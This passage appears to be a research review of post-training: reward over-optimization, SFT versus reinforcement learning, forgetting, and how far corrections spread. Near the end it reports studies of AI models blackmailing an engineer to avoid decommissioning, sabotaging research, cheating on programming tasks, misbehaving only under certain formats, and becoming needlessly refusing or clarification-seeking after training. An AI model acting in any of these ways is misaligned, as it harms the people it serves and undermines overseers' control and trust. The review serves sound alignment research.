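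Collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's answers is a more direct remedy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeating this slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time. It also finds over-optimization with DPO and with methods that only use a reward model to choose among finished answers, so skipping reinforcement learning doesn't prevent it.

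### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

A model tuned with DPO can serve as a reward model by scoring each answer as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares this implicit reward with that of an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. Using three language models, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

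On in-distribution data, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally good, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On out-of-distribution data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of them, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news, and when only the answers changed. One conjecture is that DPO has the harder task, because it must learn to write good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to recognize them.

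The difference carries over to policies trained with these rewards. In *iterative DPO*, a model writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the rankings. Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

#### Training for the worst mixture

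Another approach is to train for distribution shifts before they happen. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to minimize its loss on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training data. This resembles group DRO but needs no group labels. In each small batch of comparisons, the method moves a share ρ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two pairs with the lowest loss get no weight and the pair with the highest gets 30%.

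They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories of comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent for models built on Gemma-2B.

| ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

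At ρ = 0.2, reasoning gained 4.6 points, hard chat lost 2.5, and the average barely changed. Mandal and colleagues can't explain why reasoning in particular benefited. Larger values of ρ were harmful. At ρ = 1, the model trained on only the hardest pair in each batch, a pair that annotators may well have mislabeled, and the average fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

The same idea, which is meant to protect against shift, had a different effect when applied to DPO. At ρ = 1, the tuned model favored the preferred answer in 64.5% of ID pairs, up from 60.9%, but its score on HHH-Alignment, an OOD set, fell from 69.2% to 64.5%. At ρ = 0.8, the ID score was almost as high, and the scores on both OOD sets were better than with ordinary DPO. A developer with only ID data could not have told which of the two settings caused the OOD loss.

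#### Keeping to prompts the reward model knows

Developers can also avoid tuning on prompts unlike the reward model's training data. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that such prompts often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data and left out mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on a competition mathematics benchmark by 2%.

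Larger reward models worked better on unfamiliar answers. A reward model with 72 billion parameters scored only slightly higher on RewardBench than one with 7 billion (95.2% against 92.0%), but the two had very different effects on training. With the smaller model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while with the larger one answer lengths stayed much more stable. Adjustments such as bounding the reward extended stable training with the smaller model from 350 to 950 steps. Training with the larger model was stable without them.

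RLHF improved some abilities and damaged another, even with familiar prompts and a strong reward model. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores before and after RLHF.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (an AI judge rates answers to difficult requests) | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 |
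| IFEval (a program checks exact instructions, such as word limits) | 66.3 | 45.5 |

Mathematics and programming improved although the RLHF data contained neither. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to shorter, less repetitive reasoning. They attribute the loss on IFEval to prompts that resemble the RLHF prompts but have different requirements, since an answer that people like may still exceed a word limit. The score therefore fell on fairly familiar prompts because the standard for a good answer had changed. Later stages, including reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check, brought the IFEval score to 83.7, while the ArenaHard score fell to 85.8.

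## Imitating good answers compared with reinforcement learning

SFT and RLHF also differ in who writes the training answers. In SFT, a person or another model writes them, while in RLHF the model being trained writes its own, which researchers call *on-policy data*. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether on-policy data explains why models trained with the two methods often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

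### Two routes to a right answer

The two losses look much alike:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the demonstrations

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π itself

Here π is the model, and A(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x relative to the model's other answers to that prompt. Training makes an answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

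Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" half the time, "four" 10% of the time and a wrong number otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer removes the wrong ones and leaves the ratio of "4" to "four" unchanged. Training the model to imitate a demonstrator who always writes "four" also removes the wrong answers, but it changes that ratio.

| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement | After imitating "four" |
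|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| "four" | 10% | 17% | 100% |
| Wrong | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The KL divergence that RLHF penalizes is

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ_y new(y) log(new(y)/old(y))

The KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after imitation, although both new models are always right. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that discarding the original model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the smallest KL divergence of any distribution that is always right. It also proves that reinforcement learning ends at the always-right model nearest the original, but only when the possible models form a convex family, which neural networks generally do not.

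Training that changes a model more on one kind of input may also change it more on others. But reinforcement can only strengthen answers the model already gives. If the model never wrote a right answer to some question, reinforcement would have nothing to reward, while a single demonstration would supply a right answer.

### Card games and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on two tasks whose rules can be changed. One is a card game in which the model sees four cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trains on compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". The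 prompt always states the current rules.

The experiments also varied the visual input. In one, the model trained on cards with black suits and was tested on red ones. In another, it trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities.

Llama-3.2-Vision-11B received some initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for each. A program supplied the rewards. The table gives out-of-distribution scores in percent. For navigation with new directions, the score is the percentage of correct steps, not completed routes.

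| Task | What changed | Start | More SFT | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Face-card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | Face-card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text | Directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images | Directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images | Suit color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

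Reinforcement learning raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. But reinforcement learning gained only 3 or 4 points when the rules of the card game changed. The gain also depended on how many attempts the model had at each problem, with feedback from the program between attempts. With the same amount of computation, OOD accuracy on the text version rose by 6 points with ten attempts but by only half a point with one.

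The score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Choosing at random among the few permitted moves should score far higher than that, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

Reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without initial SFT, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore OOD accuracy.

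Other tasks show much smaller differences. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested language models on new combinations of familiar parts, such as "jump twice and turn left". After an SFT warm-up, reinforcement with a right-or-wrong reward raised a Llama model's accuracy from 11.9% to 18.5% on commands longer than those it had trained on. On a set of database queries, it raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.1%.

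### Forgetting and distance from the old model

Chu and colleagues tested the trained task under new conditions, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training on one task damages unrelated abilities, which are OOD relative to the correction data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six general benchmarks. They tried dozens of training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between new-task and benchmark scores. As the new-task score rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty can't explain the difference.

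To find out what explains forgetting, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on whether digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an image of an even digit, so there were many ways to be fully accurate. Forgetting, measured on the clothing images, followed a single curve when plotted against KL(old ‖ new) on the digits. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation across both methods, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%.

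The theorem uses this KL in the opposite direction, KL(new ‖ old), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, at 93%.

Two further tests suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose digit labels that were always right and as close as possible to the original network's outputs, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning produced the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

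Another experiment separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of penalizing bad answers. On the chemistry questions, rewarding the model's own right answers without penalizing the wrong ones worked much like full reinforcement learning. A method that penalized wrong answers but took all its answers from outside the model behaved like SFT.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Judging only by what the two methods minimize, though, one might expect reinforcement learning to lose old skills more readily. If π* is the ideal model and π the model being trained, SFT minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), which is large when π misses anything that π* does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which tolerates such omissions.

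Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to cover both, SFT forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve against 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the model had a separate curve for each, SFT lost 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely intact. They argue that a real language model is more like the second case.

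One of their results is hard to explain by the distance of the training answers alone. They ran SFT on correct answers that the original model had written. These are the nearest correct answers available, according to the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, yet the model still forgot more than it did with reinforcement learning at similar gains. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting substantially. Perhaps repeated passes over a fixed set of answers keep making those answers more likely, so the model drifts away from the distribution that produced them.

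### An early peak in SFT

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, returned to the card game and tested the model throughout SFT instead of only at the end. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. OOD accuracy kept rising until around checkpoint 140 and then declined. Meanwhile, ID accuracy continued to improve and the loss on ID test examples continued to fall, so ordinary checks for overfitting would not have caught the OOD decline.

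Reinforcement learning was then tried from many checkpoints. It restored some of the lost OOD accuracy, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and OOD accuracy rarely exceeded its early peak. At those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of ID problems. If nearly all of a model's attempts succeed or nearly all fail, their scores give little indication of which answers to prefer.

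In the card game, imitation can also discourage right answers. Many hands have several correct equations, but a demonstration contains only one. SFT raises the probability of that equation and lowers the probability of the others, whereas a program that checks the result accepts them all.

A broader test used SFT on worked mathematics solutions, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The ID columns show the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the OOD columns show the average over six benchmarks in other areas, including science, safety and instruction following.

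| Stage | Qwen-2.5-7B, ID | Qwen-2.5-7B, OOD | Qwen-2.5-3B, ID | Qwen-2.5-3B, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, at its OOD peak | 59.7 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| End of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| After reinforcement | 62.9 | 54.6 | 50.8 | 43.6 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning recovered most of the 4-point OOD loss without lowering the ID average. The recovery was uneven across tests. Compared with its scores at the SFT peak, the model finished 4 points higher on two tests of broad knowledge but 9 points lower on instruction following.

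The peak OOD score is also a generous standard of comparison, because picking the checkpoint with the best score favors lucky measurements, and a developer with only ID data couldn't find that checkpoint. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always restore the OOD accuracy lost during SFT. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behavior. After SFT, the models performed very poorly on types of question absent from the training data, and subsequent reinforcement learning did not recover the loss.

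### Fixed instructions and unequal data

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training prompts for much of the apparent failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt in one test asked for numbers instead, success fell to nearly zero.

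They then built a test in which the prompt still required numbers but only the original words counted as correct. The model's success rate on this test was close to its ID accuracy. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Chu and colleagues' navigation model may have failed for the same reason.

Giving the moves random names in each training example made the model rely on the instructions, which largely solved this problem and hardly affected ID accuracy. Harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, also required demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying the results of reinforcement learning.

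Comparisons can also be unfair when the two methods use different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one right answer per problem did worse on those tasks, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used the same number of right answers as reinforcement learning, about 39,000, its results were close. Adding 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of attempts, raised SFT to the same level as reinforcement learning. Wrong answers may help because many of their intermediate steps are correct.

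The source of the answers mattered as well as their number. With one answer per problem, SFT on answers from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model generalized better than SFT on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Mixing the two sources worked better still, and at the full data size, a mixture of 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning. As with Lin and colleagues, getting most of those answers requires running reinforcement learning first.

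Some of the differences in score probably reflect answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions have up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem 1.1%. That last score is far below guessing, which suggests that the grader often failed to find an answer in the expected form.

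### Longer training and stronger models

When OOD scores fall during SFT, training longer sometimes works better than stopping early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all at most other tasks. Over eight passes, several OOD scores first dropped and then rose above their starting values.

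The number of training steps alone does not explain this. After 640 steps in both cases, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 59.9% with eight passes over 2,500 examples and 46.8% with one pass over all 20,480.

The content of the demonstrations mattered too. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores in percent after training on different data. "Countdown" is an arithmetic game much like the card game.

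| Training data | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long Countdown solutions | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

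Training on reasoning about a toy game improved programming and science scores, which suggests that the model learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning dead ends. Training on low-quality solutions lowered every score, including mathematics. Smaller models gained little or got worse even when trained on the long solutions, and tended to produce long answers without those habits.

Safety declined despite gains elsewhere. Models trained on long solutions complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would be for educational purposes. The decline was much smaller when the training data left out the reasoning.

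Jin and colleagues saw OOD accuracy rise and then fall during SFT, whereas Ren and colleagues saw it fall and then rise. The two patterns could be parts of one longer curve. When Ren and colleagues used a high, constant learning rate for 16 passes, several scores dipped, recovered and then fell again. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling OOD score alone whether to stop or continue training.

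### Choosing gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several earlier experiments and found that SFT forgot much less with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. On tool use, these settings scored 1.03 points lower than the settings with the best new-task score but kept 9.27 more points on earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is about one question. In an experiment from Chen and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-8B learned general-knowledge questions, SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot essentially nothing.

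Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that it lowered new-task accuracy too much. Shenfeld and colleagues had searched dozens of settings and still found SFT worse. Learning rate may therefore not explain every reported difference, especially since Joshi and colleagues mostly compared SFT with an on-policy method other than reinforcement learning.

That method, *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), turns demonstrations into on-policy training. A copy of the model sees the demonstration in its prompt. The model being trained writes its own answer without seeing it, and the loss pulls its prediction for each next word toward the copy's. When the researchers chose settings by the sum of new-task gain and change in earlier abilities, Qwen2.5-7B gave these results, in percentage points:

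| New task | SFT: gained | SFT: forgotten | SDFT: gained | SDFT: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar-exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT performed about equally well on chemistry. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less, so on-policy training still had an advantage there. SDFT also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Choosing SFT's settings by the new task alone added 2.2 points in chemistry but lost 7.1 points elsewhere. Most of the forgetting was on tests that require writing an answer, such as programming, rather than on multiple-choice tests.

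### What carries over to human demonstrations

Almost none of these experiments used human feedback. Programs checked whether answers were right, and most demonstrations came from search algorithms or other language models. People write differently from models and judge less consistently than programs, so the results apply only partly to models corrected with human feedback.

For demonstrations, the most relevant question is whether the model can learn to write as the demonstrator does. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained one group of models on answers from a reinforcement-trained copy of the same base model. SFT matched the copy's in-distribution accuracy, nearly matched its OOD accuracy, and caused little forgetting. On-policy training brought no further improvement. Another group, trained on answers from a much stronger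 model or on reference solutions to puzzles, fell well short of its teachers. It also had lower OOD accuracy and forgot more than the first group.

Human-written answers are probably more like the second group's. But an outside source isn't always harmful. Ren and colleagues got broad gains from a larger model's solutions, and similar gains from those of a different developer's model.

Even perfectly correct demonstrations can introduce errors through their style. Suppose a model assigns 55% probability to a negative answer, split equally between "no" and "nope", and 45% to a positive answer, split equally between "yes" and "yeah". Its most likely single answers are "no" and "nope", at 27.5% each. It then learns from a demonstrator who writes "yes" but never "yeah", and uses "no" and "nope" equally. If this habit carries over to the original question, "yes" rises to 45% and becomes the most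 likely single answer, although the model still gives negative answers 55% of the time.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study a simplified classifier that always outputs its top answer. They prove that SFT on correct demonstrations causes errors on an old task when the demonstrator prefers one wording more strongly when giving one answer than when giving the other. Rewarding correctness causes no such errors, whoever judges it, if the classifier starts without a preference between wordings. Real language models have many such preferences before training begins, so the theorem shows a possible cause of forgetting but not how common it is.

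Developers can reduce the mismatch without giving up human demonstrations, for example by using SDFT. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) proposes another method, which transforms the demonstrations into text closer to the model's own before ordinary SFT.

### What carries over to human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human ratings keeps the advantage of on-policy data, but the reward is no longer exact. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and people approve 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of the approved answers, 0.57/(0.57 + 0.08), or about 88%, are right, compared with 100% under a perfect check. Further rounds help as long as people keep catching the remaining errors. If people approve one kind of wrong answer more often than right answers, the model gives that kind of wrong answer more often with each round.

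Fresh ratings are also expensive, because the model's answers change during training. Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers once per epoch can be enough, so people could rate answers in batches. Developers could then run SFT on the approved answers, much like Shenfeld and colleagues' method of rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones.

The evidence from human preferences is less dramatic than the results of Chu and colleagues. The RLHF summarizer of Kirk and colleagues beat SFT but was not clearly more robust to the distribution shift.

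## Corrections that hold in too few situations or spread to too many

People who correct a model usually have particular situations in mind. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss, but wants no change in emails to friends. Demonstrations and ratings seldom show where a correction should apply, so the model has to infer it. It may keep using emojis in some emails to the boss or drop them everywhere.

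### The scope of a correction

The *scope* of a correction is the set of situations where the corrected behavior should apply. A correction *under-reaches* if the model keeps its old behavior somewhere inside the scope and *over-reaches* if the model's behavior changes outside it, and the same correction can do both.

A correction's scope, the set of inputs it should apply to, can differ from the distribution of its training examples. Suppose a correction should apply to every email to the boss, but all the training examples are about scheduling. An email to the boss about the budget is OOD but in scope, so the correction should still apply. A birthday message to a friend is also OOD, but applying the correction there would be a mistake. Researchers therefore have to decide which inputs are in scope before they can score a corrected model on OOD inputs.

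The hardest inputs lie near the boundary of a correction's scope. In an example from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a correction changes a language model's answer to the question of what class of ship the USS Lawrence was. Whether the Lawrence was a Paulding-class destroyer is in scope, and the model has to infer that the answer is now "false". A question about the class of the USS Sumner is out of scope, even though its wording is almost identical to that of the corrected question.

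Mitchell and colleagues avoid changing the model's weights at all. Their system stores each correction z in a memory, and a *scope classifier* g estimates the probability that a new input x falls within the scope of z. If z* is the stored correction with the highest probability, then

answer = the original model's answer to x, if g(z*, x) < 0.5

answer = a second model's answer, given both z* and x, otherwise

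A correction can then spread too far only when the classifier wrongly matches an input to it. But someone still has to supply examples of inputs where the correction should apply and inputs where it shouldn't, so that the classifier can learn the difference. Developers who train corrections into the weights need such examples too.

### Moving a model on some prompts and holding it on others

Stephan and colleagues generate these examples automatically from one sentence of feedback. In their method, C3PO, GPT-4 first lists categories of prompts where the feedback might matter. For each category, it then writes *in-scope* prompts, to which the feedback applies, and *near-scope* prompts, which look related but need no change. Suppose the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code alone. A request to write a queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about whether Python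 or Julia is more popular is near scope. C3PO also uses unrelated prompts from a general collection of instructions.

The model being corrected answers every prompt. For each in-scope prompt, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback, which gives a pair in which the revised answer y⁺ counts as better than the original y⁻. Training minimizes

L = L_DPO(in-scope pairs) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated prompts) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope prompts)

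The DPO term moves the model toward the revised answers where the feedback applies. The SFT terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to reproduce its old answers everywhere else.

DPO can push the model further than the revisions themselves. If π⁻ is the original model and π⁺ is the same model when it revises its answers, Stephan and colleagues show that the ideal result of training on such pairs is

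π*(y|x) ∝ π⁻(y|x) · [π⁺(y|x)/π⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

Suppose the original model gives code alone half the time, and the revising model does so 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. The ideal tuned model also favors code alone by 3 to 1 when β = 1, but by 9 to 1 when β = 0.5.

The tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct and 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. The in-scope score ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the old ones did. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the change on other prompts, in either direction, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and 1 minus the out-of-scope score.

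| Method | In scope | Out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus old answers on other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

A model whose answers did not change would score 0 in both columns and 0.5 overall. By the overall score, DPO on in-scope pairs alone was worse than no correction. Adding the old answers cut the out-of-scope change from 0.52 to 0.15 and also raised the in-scope score, perhaps because DPO without them had damaged the model's answers more generally. With SFT, adding the old answers reduced out-of-scope change but weakened the correction.

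When Stephan and colleagues used a stricter constraint, penalizing any change in the model's full next-word probabilities on out-of-scope prompts, the model followed the feedback much less well on in-scope prompts. A similar penalty hardly slowed learning in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with new facts, so how tightly to constrain the model seems to depend on what it has to learn.

These results are better evidence about corrections that spread too far than about corrections that hold in too few situations. The in-scope test prompts come from the same categories as the training prompts, so any situation GPT-4 left out would be missing from both. The boundary is also GPT-4's guess at what the feedback meant. A user who also wanted code-only answers to Julia questions would consider some of the "preserved" behavior a failure.

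### Over-reach from ordinary training data

Developers can make a correction spread too far without noticing, because a model can learn the wrong rule from examples that are each correct. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace one case in Tülu 3, a language model whose developers released its training data. About 250 examples correct questions with false premises about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did.

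A model that rejects every question of this form fits the 250 examples as well as one that rejects only the false ones. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples in which the model accepts a true claim about an invention. With either change, the models rejected fewer true facts and still rejected over 90% of false ones. The examples came from a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also made the model less likely to reject true claims, so the over-rejection was partly due to examples unrelated to inventions.

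A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Every training example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team's explanation is that if nearly all the data have the form "if X, then Y" and X is always true, a model can lower its loss just as well by learning "always Y".

Safety training can spread too far and make models worse at legitimate tasks that use *tools* (programs the model calls to search files, send emails or run code). *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B before and after fine-tuning on a dataset meant to make tool-using models safer. The model's scores on two benchmarks of legitimate tool use fell from 64% to 17% and from 86% to 65%. The dataset's creators had reported little loss of usefulness, but they had measured it on easier tasks.

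A lower tool-use score doesn't show whether the model has become too cautious or has lost the ability to use tools. The Google DeepMind team found that training data without tool calls sometimes made a model worse at making them. The model might then give a made-up reason for not acting, which can look like a refusal on a safety test. Mixing in the ordinary data from the model's earlier fine-tuning helped.

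### Chat feedback and models that act

The opposite failure occurs when developers correct a model in conversation and then let it act with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the safety data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats based on human feedback, with no tool use. This had been enough when people used models mainly for chat.

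Training with human feedback was not enough to keep Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in a set of fictional tests where it works as an agent. In one, it reads a company's emails, which reveal that the company is about to decommission it and contain evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the engineer in charge. In other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of test.

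Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate of unethical choices only to 15%. They then generated new answers using prompts with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers made the same safe choices but more often discussed the ethics of the situation.

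Their best alternative, called "difficult advice", is quite different from the tests. A *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model has no tools, and its own interests are not at stake.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, safe choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, safe choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
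| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | – | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment, which matters more because a model trained on near-copies of a test may improve only on that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such near-copies and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them.

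Models wrote all of these corrections. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each question and answer, then reviewed the answer against a section of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting point, so advice conversations need more than an ethical topic to help much. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice or both, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons.

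Other studies have found similar differences between conversation and action. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had also become misaligned in other ways. RLHF with chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). MacDiarmid and colleagues called this *context-dependent misalignment*. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), some models wrote refusals while making the prohibited tool call.

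### Misbehavior that depends on the format

The cue that separates good from bad behavior can be much less obvious than the presence of tools. Dubiński and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user may give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. One proposed remedy is to mix the insecure code with harmless conversations.

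Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on such mixtures and asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, 22.3% were misaligned. With 90% insecure code, the rates were below 0.4% without the instruction and 25.0% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rates at 20% insecure code were at most 2.1% without the instruction and 31.2% with it.

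In *conditional misalignment*, the model misbehaves broadly, but only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data. A developer who tested a model trained on the mixture with only ordinary questions would conclude that the remedy had worked.

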